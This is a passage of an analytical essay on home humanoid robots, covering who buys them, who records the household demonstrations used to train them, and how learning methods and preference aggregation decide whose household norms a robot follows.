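The 1,461 respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, and the survey compares them with the site's American workers. About 75% were white, 55.5% were men and 43.4% were women. Most had incomes between $30,000 and $150,000, with more in the lower half of that range. Only 5.7% reported a disability, although disabled people may have more to gain from a home robot than most. The survey's creators acknowledge this and suggest separate surveys of disabled and elderly people.

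Ray, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why Automate This?*, used the same responses to investigate why people want to automate some chores and not others. They report 1,949 participants and don't explain the difference. They sorted the activities into the categories of the American Time Use Survey, then ranked the categories by desire for automation, by time spent and by how people said they felt during the activities.

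The time people spent on an activity had almost no relationship with how much they wanted a robot to do it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). They were keener to hand over activities that made them less happy (a correlation of −0.36 with happiness) or caused more pain (0.30 with pain). Preparing food takes more time than any other household activity, but it was the one they least wanted automated. Cleaning up afterwards ranked high, so clearing the table is a reasonable task for a home robot, at least for Americans like these.

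The desire for automation was associated with stress among women (0.32) and with unhappiness among men (−0.36). Men ranked laundry and sewing much higher for automation than women did, while women ranked repairs and garden care higher. In general, each group wanted to automate the work it did less of than the other. Ray and colleagues suggest that they may want someone or something else to do this work for them. If so, the person who wants a robot for a chore, such as a husband who wants one for the laundry, may not be the person who knows how the family likes it done.

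Middle-income respondents wanted to hand over activities that people in their income group found less enjoyable and less meaningful. In the low-income and high-income groups, Ray and colleagues found no significant link between wanting to hand over an activity and the time spent on it or any feeling about it.

These results are suggestive at best. Different people answered the three surveys, so the correlations describe activities rather than individuals. Six of the 42 rank correlations in the main table passed the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about two. The finding for high earners is weaker still, because they made up only 2% of the robot survey's respondents, roughly 30 to 40 people. There is therefore very little evidence about which chores the likeliest buyers of a $20,000 robot want it to do.

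## Who supplies the data that robot companies collect?

Companies train robots on public datasets and on other data that is harder to inspect. Most of this other data might come from the people who buy the robots. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* predicts that early adopters will in effect help train the next generation of robots. If so, the household norms in the data would largely be those of people who can afford a $20,000 robot.

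As of late 2026, companies get far more recordings of housework from people they pay to make them than from early adopters of home robots. Many of these paid workers live in countries where few households could afford a humanoid. Early adopters still matter, partly because their robots could eventually record a great deal and partly because some companies already choose whose homes to film with those buyers in mind.

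### Buyers

Customers reserved 10,000 NEOs within five days of the launch in October 2025, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), which was all that 1X expected to make in the following year. But a reservation requires only a $200 deposit, according to the product page, 1X's *NEO*. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the deposit buys a place on a waiting list with no promised date, and customers can get it back until 14 days after the company invites them to buy. The deposits total about $2 million, compared with $200 million if all 10,000 robots were sold, and some people on the list may never own a robot.

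1X planned to deliver the first NEO robots to private customers in the United States by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026) still called NEO an upcoming robot in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*. Its buyers had therefore probably supplied few recordings by then, if any.

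The first households to receive NEO will be those that can pay in full. Jang and colleagues promised priority delivery to people who pay $20,000 and later delivery to subscribers, who pay $499 a month. Merritt (2025) adds in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that subscribers must commit to six months, so a household could try the robot for just under $3,000. The subscription should bring in people with less money, but only after the first owners' robots have started recording.

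The best evidence on who buys home robots early still comes from *Housewives or Technophiles?* (2008), for which Ja-Young Sung and colleagues surveyed 379 owners of the Roomba robot vacuum. Men and women were equally likely to own one, and owners tended to be young, with a good education or a technical background. NEO costs many times as much as a Roomba did, so its first owners are probably richer and may well be older. If they otherwise resemble Roomba owners, they will include many engineers and few people who left school early.

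The documents a customer accepts when reserving a NEO don't cover what happens to the robot's recordings. The pre-order terms don't mention training data, and 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers things like payment details and browsing history. Customers see the terms of sale only when 1X invites them to buy. The clearest published statement is in the company's FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025). According to the FAQ, 1X uses data from tasks in the home to build NEO's "base intelligence", and owners can opt out. The word "base" suggests that a recording from one family's kitchen could affect how the robot behaves in all other homes.

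The opt-out protects privacy, but it probably also changes whose norms enter the data. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot learning from data gathered in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 48 were happy with the idea and 340 thought it sounded awful. The largest group, 409 people, were unsure but liked the thought of a robot housekeeper. The respondents were self-selected readers of a technology site, so the proportions mean little. Still, keeping outsiders from seeing into the home is a household norm, and families who hold it strongly are the most likely to opt out or never buy the robot.

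Owners can also limit what NEO sees. The Robot Report describes "no go" zones that the robot won't enter and a setting that blurs people's faces. A family that kept NEO out of the bedrooms would contribute no data about how it keeps those rooms. A family that opted out after a year could stop new recordings, but its way of stacking bowls might already be part of the model. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer, told TechRadar that it is virtually impossible to completely undo a model's training on someone's data.

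### The homes that come before the buyers'

In April 2026, 1X was giving employees priority over customers for the robots leaving its California factory, so that staff could develop the robots and test them at home. It wanted more employees to take one. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* (2026) also describes the early output as going to internal testing. An employee's home is a better test than a laboratory because it has real cupboards and perhaps children, but every one of these homes includes someone who works for 1X.

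Customers have had some influence without recording anything. By April, 1X had talked to dozens of customers about what they needed and was using their answers to decide on NEO's features. Those conversations may affect which chores the robot learns first, though the customers interviewed are a tiny share of the 10,000 people on the list.

iRobot, which makes the Roomba, also relied on testers. In December 2022, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that pictures from inside people's homes, including one of a woman on the toilet, had reached online groups for contract workers in Venezuela. The workers' job was to label what the pictures showed. iRobot replied that the pictures came from modified test robots, and that the people living with them were employees or paid recruits who had agreed to the recording. The company had therefore collected a large set of pictures of real homes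 without drawing on its ordinary customers.

Other makers of home robots have also collected data from people who are not their buyers. Christopher (2025) reported in *AI robots' 'physical' education* that Figure arranged with the property company Brookfield to capture footage inside 100,000 homes. If Brookfield rents out those homes, the households in the data will have a landlord in common rather than an interest in robots. Sunday had collected glove recordings from more than 500 homes by late 2025, before it had sold a robot. Weave, a small Californian company, is closer to the popular idea that buyers train robots. It has offered a stationary laundry-folding machine to homes around San Francisco, with remote staff correcting its mistakes.

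Most humanoids aren't in homes. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotic-hand company LinkerBot, estimated that buyers installed about 20,000 of them in 2025. He told Bloomberg that only a few thousand are actually working and that customers bought most of the rest for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Marco Wang, an analyst at Interact Analysis, instead thinks most of the Chinese machines went to training and research. On either account, few families live with one. Some NEOs will go to workplaces too, since 1X has agreed to supply up to 10,000 by 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT, in fields such as logistics and health care.

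### Paid recorders

Yang's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* describes the largest collection effort for which there are good figures. Micro1, a company in Palo Alto, pays about 4,000 people in 71 countries to film themselves doing chores. It sends each person a head mount for a camera, filming instructions and a list of chores ranging from cooking to pet care. Each must submit at least ten hours of video a week. Together they submit more than 160,000 hours a month, so about every two days Micro1 collects as many hours as there are in HubEgo-100K, the largest public dataset in the earlier table.

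The method is popular because it needs no robot. A company pays for a phone or camera and an hourly wage, which Yang puts at $5 to $20 depending on the region. The method also seems to work. Nvidia reported in February 2026 that adding more than 20,000 hours of first-person video to a robot's training raised its success at tasks such as rolling T-shirts by more than half.

NEO's buyers could quickly match Micro1 in hours recorded. If 1X delivered all 10,000 robots, each would need to record only about 16 hours a month, or half an hour a day. But most of those hours wouldn't be demonstrations, because a NEO working on its own would record what it already does. Only the sessions in which someone steered it would show how a person does the chore. Paid recorders are therefore likely to remain the larger source of demonstrations for some time after deliveries begin.

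The lowest-paid people who supply this data earn far less than the people who buy the robots. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a 25-year-old housewife in Chennai who films herself slicing mangoes and washing dishes. The data company Objectways pays her 250 rupees, a little over two dollars, per hour of video. She told AFP that she might get a robot one day, but at that rate she would have to film full time for about four or five years to earn the price of a NEO.

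Her recordings show the worker's own kitchen, but others in the same business are filmed in rooms that aren't anyone's home. Objectways also has a studio furnished to imitate an apartment, where Rani N., a 21-year-old engineering graduate, films herself folding towels on nearly every part of the bed. She makes around 90 videos a day, each about four minutes long. After several thousand hours of filming, the company changes the wallpaper to give clients more variety. This may help a robot recognise a towel in an unfamiliar bedroom, but it doesn't show the robot other ways to fold one.

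Much of the collection in China also takes place in purpose-built centres. Yang reports plans for at least 60, while the Miami Herald counts more than 40 state-owned centres, where hundreds of people work. Scale AI, an American data company, has recorded 100,000 hours using a laboratory in San Francisco, so a large amount of footage can come from very few rooms.

Recordings can also pass through several companies before they reach a robot maker. Qanat Consulting Services, a subcontractor of Objectways in the state of Andhra Pradesh, has 2,000 contributors and supplies about a dozen larger data firms. Each firm may add its own rules or remove details about the worker. A robot maker might have to ask its supplier's supplier which region's kitchens its model learned from.

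Paid recorders have some say over what they film. Arian Sadeghi, who runs robotics data at Micro1, said that the company encourages them to record anything they would want a robot to do for them. In the survey behind BEHAVIOR-1K, workers on an American website chose the chores. Micro1 offers a similar choice to people in 71 countries, though workers paid by the hour have reason to film whatever is easiest. Sadeghi also said that the company hadn't yet covered human interactions, so its recordings are unlikely to help a robot decide whether to reach between two people talking at dinner.

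Shift, an online marketplace set up by the German company MicroAGI, gives clients free services from workers who wear cameras, so the footage records the workers' habits in the clients' homes. When a writer for The Free Press used it, two cleaners wiped the windows and vacuumed the rugs while a chef cooked sea bass with saffron orzo. All three wore baseball caps fitted with cameras, and the footage went to an AI laboratory.

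The clutter and furniture in such a recording belong to the client, but the cleaner, or an employer who trained her, determines the order in which she deals with them. Someone who cleans several homes a day may well use the same routine in all of them. The client can ask for something different, though a client who is paying nothing is perhaps less likely to. A robot trained on this footage would learn from an affluent client's living room and a working cleaner's idea of how to tidy it. If the client later moved a cushion back to where it belonged, the recording would not include that correction.

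### Operators

NEO owners can book 1X employees to steer the robot through unfamiliar chores, and these employees bring their own habits. 1X advertised the job in *Robot Operator* (2025). Operators would work in person in Palo Alto and follow standard operating procedures, at first in a laboratory and later in homes. They would also set up scenes, collect data to the company's quality standards, and label it.

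Suppose a family books a session for putting away the dishes after dinner. The operator can open the cupboards and put each bowl with others like it, which will often be right. But the operator can't tell from the camera that one white bowl is for milk and an identical one is for meat. Part of the appeal of a scheduled service is that the family can go out, and if they do, there is no one at home to ask or to object. The operator will then follow the procedure or do whatever seems normal to someone living in or near Palo Alto.

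Operators may soon be much further away. Tutor Intelligence, a company near Boston, already trains robot arms for factory work with a team split between Mexico, the Philippines and Boston. Ulrik Stig Hansen of Encord, which manages data for robotics companies, told Christopher about plans for warehouses in Eastern Europe where large teams would steer robots located around the world. Distance hardly matters for factory work, because the factory can specify every movement, but in a home the operator's country would influence the robot alongside the buyer's and the company's.

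Owners can also steer NEO themselves, using a virtual-reality headset and controllers to demonstrate tasks, according to The Next Web. This is the only arrangement in which a resident both provides the home and shows the robot how to do the task. What the robot learns still depends on which resident wears the headset. If the mother does the laundry but the father likes gadgets, the robot may learn to fold shirts from him, even though he never folds them.

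### How an instruction sheet replaces a habit

Companies often give the people they pay exact instructions. Christopher watched Naveen Kumar, a 28-year-old engineering graduate, fold hand towels at Objectways in the southern Indian town of Karur. Kumar had to take each towel from a basket on the right using only his right hand, shake it straight with both hands, fold it neatly three times, and put it in the left corner of the desk. If this took more than a minute, or he missed a step, he had to start again.

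Kumar has presumably folded towels at home all his life, but these rules leave almost no room for his own habits, because they fix which hand he uses, the number of folds, the place and the pace. The client for the videos was in the United States, so an American robot trained on an Indian worker's folding may learn nothing about how Indian households keep their linen. The university laboratories behind EgoVerse similarly required everyone to fold a T-shirt in three. Such rules have a good technical basis, since consistent recordings are easier to label and to learn from.

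Clients can also be particular about the room, which can rule out a household's own furniture. Dev Mandal, a 20-year-old in Bengaluru, started a business that offered Indian labour for recording movements. His clients specified everything down to the exact colour of the table, and one set-up required purple lights. These demands made it hard to earn money even at Indian wages, and Mandal gave up the business.

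Rules about filming can affect habits too. Sriramyachandra's app blares "hands not detected" when she isn't recording properly. This gives her a reason to work with both hands in front of her, even if she would normally reach behind a pile of plates without looking.

Rejecting videos can further change which habits appear in the data, even when no rule mentions those habits. Suppose 100 recorders each film themselves loading a dishwasher, and 60 of them rinse the plates first. Rinsing takes time, so those videos are more likely to exceed the company's time limit. The company rejects 40 of the 60 videos with rinsing and 10 of the 40 without, which leaves 20 with rinsing and 30 without. Rinsing then appears in only 40% of the accepted videos, though 60% of the recorders did it.

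The numbers in this example are invented, but companies do reject a lot of footage. Ravi Rajalingam, the founder of Objectways, told Yang that only about half of the footage his contractors submit is usable. Kumar said his team sometimes has to delete 150 or 200 videos because of small mistakes in folding or placing things. Rejecting blurred footage probably doesn't change how common each of the recorders' habits is in the data, but a company that rejects footage because an item is in the wrong place is deciding where that item belongs.

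Recorders can follow their own habits when the instructions are vague. Someone whose list includes "clean the kitchen" must still decide what to do with the leftover rice, unless the instructions cover it. Recordings made from the most detailed instructions may therefore reflect the client's norms rather than the recorder's. The table shows the home used for each kind of recording and the person or company that mainly decides how the chore is done. The last column is a judgement based on the accounts above.

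| Recording | Whose home | Who mainly decides how |
|---|---|---|
| NEO steered by a 1X employee | A buyer's or an employee's | The operator, within 1X's procedures |
| NEO steered by its owner | The buyer's | The resident wearing the headset |
| Paid recorder filming at home | The recorder's | The recorder, where the instructions leave a choice |
| Paid recorder in a studio | Nobody's | The instruction sheet |
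| Shift's cleaners and chefs | The client's | The worker, unless the client asks for something else |
| Worker at a collection centre | Nobody's | The centre or its client |

A resident of the buyer's home decides how to do the chore in only one row of the table. The table leaves out annotators, who have a smaller influence. Kumar's team also marks the towels in each video and classifies every movement, and a robot's planner learns from such descriptions. A worker who labels a bowl of rice "food waste" has decided that the rice isn't worth keeping, even if someone else filmed it.

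### Filming for the expected buyer

About 90% of Rajalingam's customers are in the United States, and they assume that Americans have the money to adopt humanoids early. Some will therefore pay more for recordings from American homes, where wages can be up to triple those in India or Vietnam. Rajalingam said that kitchens and broomsticks differ between the countries. He collects recordings all over the world because variety is useful, but added that "it depends where you are going to place your robots first".

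Early adopters can therefore affect the data before any of them owns a robot, but cost limits this effect. A client could buy up to three hours of Indian or Vietnamese footage for the price of one American hour. A company that is short of money, or that mainly wants its robot to grip unfamiliar objects, has reason to buy the cheaper footage, while one that worries about its first reviews from American customers may prefer the American footage.

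A client that pays extra for data from American homes gets American equipment, such as large fridges and dishwashers that people actually use, but the homes may not resemble those of its customers. Someone who films an American kitchen for an hourly wage may rent a small apartment, cook for four on a budget and save all the leftover rice, while someone who orders a NEO may eat out three times a week and throw the rice away. At $20 an hour, the top of Yang's range, the person filming would have to work 1,000 hours to earn the price of the robot.

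## What does a robot learn when its demonstrations disagree?

A company that buys footage from Chennai, hires operators in Palo Alto and films its own employees' kitchens may train one model on all of it, and for many chores the recordings will disagree. In some, people put leftover rice in the fridge, and in others they throw it away. Whether the robot saves or discards the rice then depends on the formula that scores how well the policy matches the recordings, and on how the trained policy picks one action out of several. Engineers choose both mainly for technical reasons, but these choices also affect how often the robot does what a household in the minority wants.

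### Copying the mixture

The usual formula rewards a policy for giving a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did. As Physical Intelligence sets it out for models like π0.5, training looks for the policy *π* that maximises

E[log *π*(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*)]

This is the log probability that the policy gives to the recorded action *a*, given what the robot senses (*o*) and the instruction (*ℓ*), averaged over all the recordings. The method is called maximum likelihood.

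Suppose 80% of the homes in the data (type A) keep their bowls at the left end of a long shelf, and the other 20% (type B) keep them at the right end. The kitchens are otherwise alike, and every home supplies the same number of demonstrations. If the policy gives the left end a probability of *q*, its average score is 0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*). This score is highest when *q* = 0.8, where its slope, 0.8/*q* − 0.2/(1 − *q*), is zero. A policy that was certain of the left end would score minus infinity, because it would give one demonstration in five a probability of zero.

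The best policy under this formula therefore reproduces the disagreement in the data. If *h* stands for the type of household, the general result is

*π*(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*) = Σ P(*h* | *o*, *ℓ*) × *p*(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*, *h*), summed over all types *h*

Each type of household counts in proportion to how probable it is, given what the robot sees and what someone has asked it to do.

The robot still has to choose where to put the bowl. It can sample, choosing an action at random according to the learned probabilities, or it can always take the most common action. A setting called the temperature allows behavior between these two. At a temperature of one half, for example, the robot squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one.

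| How the robot chooses | Right in A homes | Right in B homes | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the mixture | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Samples at a temperature of one half | 94% | 6% | 76% |
| Always takes the commonest action | 100% | 0% | 80% |

A developer who looked only at the last column would choose the bottom row, which never gets the bowls right in a B home. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem, in which training on data that misrepresent the population improves the average by serving the better-represented groups.

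Sampling is a poor compromise, though. The B family would still find its bowls at the wrong end four nights out of five, and the A family would now have the same problem one night in five, so neither could learn where to look. Random variation is harmless when the robot chooses between two equally good grips on a bowl, but people expect the robot to follow a household norm the same way every night.

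### Averaging

Some policies output a single movement instead of a set of probabilities, and training penalises the squared distance between that movement and the demonstrator's. If A homes put the bowls at 0 cm along the shelf and B homes put them at 100 cm, a policy that always chose position *x* would have an average penalty of 0.8*x*² + 0.2(100 − *x*)². This is smallest at 20 cm, where neither group puts them. Penalising the plain distance would instead give 0 cm, exactly where the A homes put them.

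*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, by Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), suggests how much disagreement between demonstrations can hurt a robot's performance. They trained simulated robots on recordings from six operators, normally with a policy that could represent several clusters of movements. When they replaced it with a policy that output only one movement, the success rate fell by up to 58% in relative terms. The largest drop was in a task where two arms had to fetch a hammer and hand it over. Averaging the operators' different strategies probably explains part of the drop, although the experiment didn't isolate that effect.

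Newer models mostly avoid the problem. π0.5 uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement in ten steps. Training penalises squared error in the direction of those steps rather than in the final movement, so different random starts can lead to either end of the shelf and should rarely lead to the middle.

### Which recordings count for more

The 80% in the example is a share of training examples, which may differ from the share of homes. In its final stage, π0.5 trains only on successful robot recordings below a fixed length. If B families took longer to do the dishes, this limit would push the B share below 20%, as a paid recorder's time limit would.

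Developers also decide how often each source appears in training. Punamiya and colleagues drew half of every training batch from human video and half from robot data, although they had far fewer hours of robot data. For one of their robots, an hour of operator-controlled robot data counted about two to eight times as much as an hour of human video, depending on the task. With those weights, an operator's habit could outweigh the habits of several people filmed doing the chore by hand.

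Some people also have more influence than others over the planner. Physical Intelligence had expert users talk a robot through household tasks, choosing each step. These sessions made up about 11% of the examples that taught π0.5 to choose steps for its mobile robots, but the model performed significantly worse without them. If one of those experts always said "throw away the food" before "pick up the plate", that order could influence the planner more than its share of the data suggests.

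### When the kitchen gives a clue

So far the robot has had no way to tell the two types of home apart. Suppose 90% of B homes have a second dish rack on the counter, but only 10% of A homes do. Then out of every 100 homes, 18 are B homes with a second rack and 8 are A homes with one. A robot that sees a second rack should give type B a probability of 18/26, or 69%. If there is no second rack, the probability should be 2/74, or about 3%.

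This helps a lot. A robot that always takes the most common action for what it sees would now be right in 90% of A homes and 90% of B homes. A robot that samples would be right in 91% of A homes and 63% of B homes. The averaging policy would also improve, putting the bowls at 69 cm when it saw the rack and 3 cm when it didn't. It would still miss both ends of the shelf.

But the same clue wouldn't help a smaller minority. If only 5% of the homes were type B, seeing the rack would raise the probability of B to only 32%. A robot that took the most common action would keep using the left end and would be wrong in every B home. With a clue this reliable, the rack changes this robot's choice only if B homes make up more than a tenth of the data. If they were one home in a hundred, the clue would have to be more than 99 times as common in B homes as in A homes to change it. A second dish rack therefore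 probably wouldn't be enough to protect families that keep meat and milk dishes apart.

Clues can also mislead the robot, which would treat A homes that happen to own a second rack like B homes, without anyone at the company necessarily intending it. Londoño and colleagues point out that a model can pick up a characteristic such as gender from recordings of how people walk, even if nobody labelled it. A home robot might similarly link the pictures on a wall to a way of keeping house.

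The best clue to where a bowl goes is probably where the other bowls are. A policy could learn to put each bowl next to similar ones, as an operator who opens the cupboards can, without guessing about the family. But the cupboards in its demonstrations would need to have things in them already, so it couldn't learn this from a studio that began every recording with empty shelves.

### Learning from comparisons

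Developers can also train a model on people's judgements. Raters pick the option they prefer from each pair, and the model learns from many such choices to score each option. Chatbot developers commonly use this method, and it could teach a robot's planner what to do with leftovers.

The standard model gives each option *a* a score *u*(*a*). It assumes that people choose *a* over *b* with probability e<sup>*u*(*a*)</sup> / (e<sup>*u*(*a*)</sup> + e<sup>*u*(*b*)</sup>), so choices are more predictable when the scores are further apart. It also assumes that everyone shares the same scores, so any disagreement counts as noise. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) examined what happens when people differ for reasons the model can't see, such as income or upbringing, which they call hidden context.

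The learned scores provably rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option credit for every comparison it wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of options that are equally likely to be drawn, and a model that can give any option any score.

Suppose 60% of raters rank refrigerating the rice first, discarding it second, and leaving it out last. The other 40% rank discarding it first, leaving it out second, and refrigerating it last. Each row of the table shows the share of raters who prefer that option to each of the others.

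| Option | Over refrigerating | Over discarding | Over leaving out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerate | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Discard | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| Leave out | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

Discarding wins, although a majority prefers refrigerating the rice to either alternative. Fitting the standard model to these percentages produces scores that imply people prefer discarding to refrigerating about 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. One set of scores can't describe two groups with different rankings, so the fitted scores are a compromise, and they get the most important comparison wrong.

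Including the option to leave the rice out decides the result, even though it is nobody's first choice. If the company removed that option, refrigerating the rice would win by 60 to 40. Whoever writes the list can therefore influence the robot's default without expressing a view about rice.

Raters can also influence the result by lying. If the 60% pretended that they would rather leave the rice out than discard it, the totals would be 1.2 for refrigerating, 1.0 for leaving out and 0.8 for discarding, so refrigerating, their real first choice, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count is well known for giving voters this incentive. A paid rater with no stake in the robot has little reason to lie, but buyers whose feedback trained their own robots might.

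Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company whose chatbot advises students applying to college. If 80% of its customers come from high-income families, most will prefer answers that leave out a grant for poorer students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority and very costly for the students who need it. Early adopters of a $20,000 robot could have the same effect if their choices determined what it did in everyone's kitchen.

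Asking for ratings instead of choices would solve part of this problem. A model trained to predict ratings by squared error learns the average, so a few very strong objections can outweigh many mild preferences, but only if the scale lets raters express how strongly they object. Suppose 90% of raters give 5 out of 5 for washing all the dishes together and 4 for washing them in two groups, while the 10% who keep meat and milk apart give 1 and 5. Washing together still wins, by 4.6 to 4.1, because the minority can't rate a ruined set of dishes below 1. A scale with no lower limit would fix that, but it would give the most influence to whoever exaggerated most. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

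They propose having the model learn a range of scores for each option. A wide range shows that people disagree, and the developer can avoid options that some people rate very badly. They tested this on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When prompts were designed to elicit a harmful answer, a standard model preferred that answer 25% of the time. Choosing by the low end of the range cut this to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy about helpfulness. A robot that applied the same caution would wash the dishes in two groups, which takes longer but avoids ruining anyone's dishes.

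### Do more homes and more demonstrators help?

Experiments on variety in training data have mostly been encouraging. According to Amirian and colleagues' summary of the published evidence, robots cope better with new places as the number of training environments and objects grows, while extra demonstrations in the same place soon stop helping.

Physical Intelligence's experiment is the closest to ordinary housework. The company trained versions of π0.5 on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, and gave each version the same number of distinct samples so that only the variety differed. It then tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms that weren't in their training data. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 roughly matched a comparison model trained in the test rooms. A model trained on the same 104 locations but without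 the data from other robots and the web did significantly worse, so variety in homes wasn't enough by itself.

The scoring left little room for other ways of doing the chores. The robot got one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for placing it in the sink. A robot that stacked the dirty dishes neatly beside the sink, as some families do, would have scored 4 out of 8. For making the bed, the robot got points for putting two pillows at the head and for straightening the blanket "very neatly", and the scorer decided what counted as neat. The comparison with the model trained in the test rooms also can't show whether a robot learns residents' norms, because nobody lived in those rooms.

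Punamiya and colleagues separated the effect of more places from the effect of more people. One laboratory recorded 16 demonstrators in 16 scenes, folding T-shirts and putting cups on saucers. In one test, the researchers divided two hours of recordings from a single scene among 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 people, then measured how well the model predicted the movements of a seventeenth person. For T-shirts, the error fell with every increase in the number of people. For cups, the error changed unevenly at first but fell with larger groups. Spreading eight hours over eight scenes and raising the number of people from 4 to 12 helped with both tasks.

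Adding scenes helped more reliably than adding demonstrators. When both the scenes and the people in the test were new, eight demonstrators gave better predictions than four for T-shirts, but slightly worse ones for cups. Punamiya and colleagues suggest that in such a constrained task, the extra people may have added more noise than useful variety.

The model's improvement at predicting a stranger is only limited evidence that it would help households unlike those in the data. All the demonstrators had the same instructions, so they differed in how they moved and hardly at all in what they were trying to achieve. The researchers also acknowledge that they measured only prediction error in this experiment and did not run a robot.

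That error was a squared error, which would be misleading for norms. In the bowl example, always choosing 20 cm suits nobody, yet it has the lowest average squared error, at 1,600. Always choosing the majority's end gives 2,000, and sampling from the true mixture gives 3,200.

Mandlekar and colleagues' experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. They compared 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator with 300 by six operators, who recorded 50 each. Two of the six were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. The table shows success rates in simulation for a policy that worked from camera images and a short memory of what had just happened.

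| Task | One expert, 200 demonstrations | Six operators, 300 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100% | 100% |
| Put a can in a bin | 98% | 96% |
| Fit a square nut on a rod | 82% | 77% |
| Fetch a hammer and hand it over | 72% | 42% |

The robot trained on the six operators' demonstrations had 50% more of them to learn from, but it did no better on the easiest task and worse on the rest. When the robot received the objects' exact positions instead of images, the gap on the hammer task shrank to six percentage points (71% against 65%).

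The operators differed in skill as well as strategy, so the comparison mixes the effects of both. Some results suggest that variety is manageable. When the policy was given exact positions, adding a memory raised its success on the nut task by about 5 points with the expert's data and 25 points with the six operators' data. One plausible reason is that the last few movements show which strategy is under way, so memory serves the same purpose as the second dish rack. Adding the two weakest operators' recordings to those of the two best raised success from 66% to 73% for the policy with a memory, but lowered it from 59% to 47% for one without.

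Researchers still use the six operators' recordings to test how methods cope with varied strategies, for instance in *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026). But the operators all had the same goal of putting a square nut in its one right place, so their recordings can't test how a method handles differences between households over where a bowl belongs.

None of these experiments measured how well the results fit residents' norms. That would require asking the people in each test home to judge the result, or at least counting how many things they moved afterwards. Training on more homes might not improve such a score much. With 10,000 homes in the data instead of 100, the policy would estimate the 80/20 split more accurately. But without a visible clue to which kind of home it was in, it would still be right only 20% of the time in B homes if it sampled, and never if it took the most common action.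 Extra homes help with norms mainly by teaching the model which visible clues go with which way of living.

### The pull towards one standard way

These results give developers good reason to have everyone do a chore the same way. An expert following one method gives cleaner data than six people following their own, and it is easier to write a rule than to improve the algorithm. The companies that supplied most of EgoVerse told demonstrators to use a consistent strategy for each step and to act decisively, without hesitating or correcting themselves. These instructions remove moments such as someone hesitating before throwing away a bowl of rice.

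In a grocery-packing task studied by Punamiya and colleagues, people opened the bag with both hands and then put the items in, while the operators of one robot propped the bag open with one gripper and filled it with the other. Adding the human recordings made this robot worse at the task, although the two other robots improved. The researchers attribute the decline to the difference in strategy, which they think the robot's body forced on its operators. An engineer would naturally respond by asking everyone to open the bag the same way.

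The scoring added its own rule that an item counted only if it went into the bag in left-to-right order. A robot that put the tins at the bottom and the eggs on top would have lost points whenever that broke the order.

Standardising demonstrations makes sense when they differ only in how people move. For household norms, it replaces an 80/20 mixture with a single answer. A policy trained on the mixture serves B homes badly, but it has practised putting bowls at the right-hand end, so a resident could ask for that and be requesting a familiar action. If every demonstration follows the standard way, the policy has no examples of the other way to draw on, whatever clues the kitchen offers. Developers could keep both by labelling each recording with the way the person did the chore, so that the model can use the difference. That takes more work than writing one rule, and someone has to notice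 the difference first.

### Where should a robot wait?

*Don't Park There! Learning Socially-Appropriate Robot Parking Spots in the Home* (Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study, uses the views of people who live with Astro, the company's small wheeled robot, to try to predict where it should wait when it has nothing to do. This is a better test of norms than putting a dish in a sink, because which spot is correct depends on the people who live there.

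Eighty-four people who had lived with Astro for at least two weeks marked good and bad waiting areas on a floor plan of their home. This gave 47,618 possible positions, of which 23% were good and 42% bad. The rest were unmarked and counted as neutral. The researchers then trained one model on all the homes. For each position, it used a square of floor plan 3.2 metres wide to estimate the probability that the spot was bad, neutral or good.

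The model matched users' markings better than an earlier method that only kept the robot out of walking paths. On a scale where a bad spot scores 0, a neutral one 0.5 and a good one 1, the spots it picked averaged about 0.57. The best possible average was 0.65, because some rooms had no good spot. The improvement was small by this measure, but the model had learned several widely shared preferences. Users disliked having the robot in hallways, even wide ones, and in openings between rooms. Some also marked dead ends such as bathrooms as bad, even where there was enough space to get past.

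Users disagreed on other points. One wanted Astro near a wall, where nobody would trip over it. Another preferred it in the open, "visible when people are around", and didn't mind it in the middle of the room. The researchers had chosen to predict three separate categories partly because some users might like a spot that others considered inappropriate.

But the robot needs one number per spot to rank them, so the model's last step is to average the categories, counting good as 1, neutral as 0.5 and bad as 0. This discards the disagreement just before the robot decides where to go. A spot that half of users like and half dislike gets 0.5, the same as a spot that everyone is neutral about. If 60% like it and 40% dislike it, it gets 0.6 and ranks above the neutral spot.

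All 84 users were employees of a technical company, and 83% were paid participants from its programme for testing products before release. Bryant and colleagues acknowledge that this limited the variety of users. Each plan also recorded one participant's preferences, which the other residents may not have shared.

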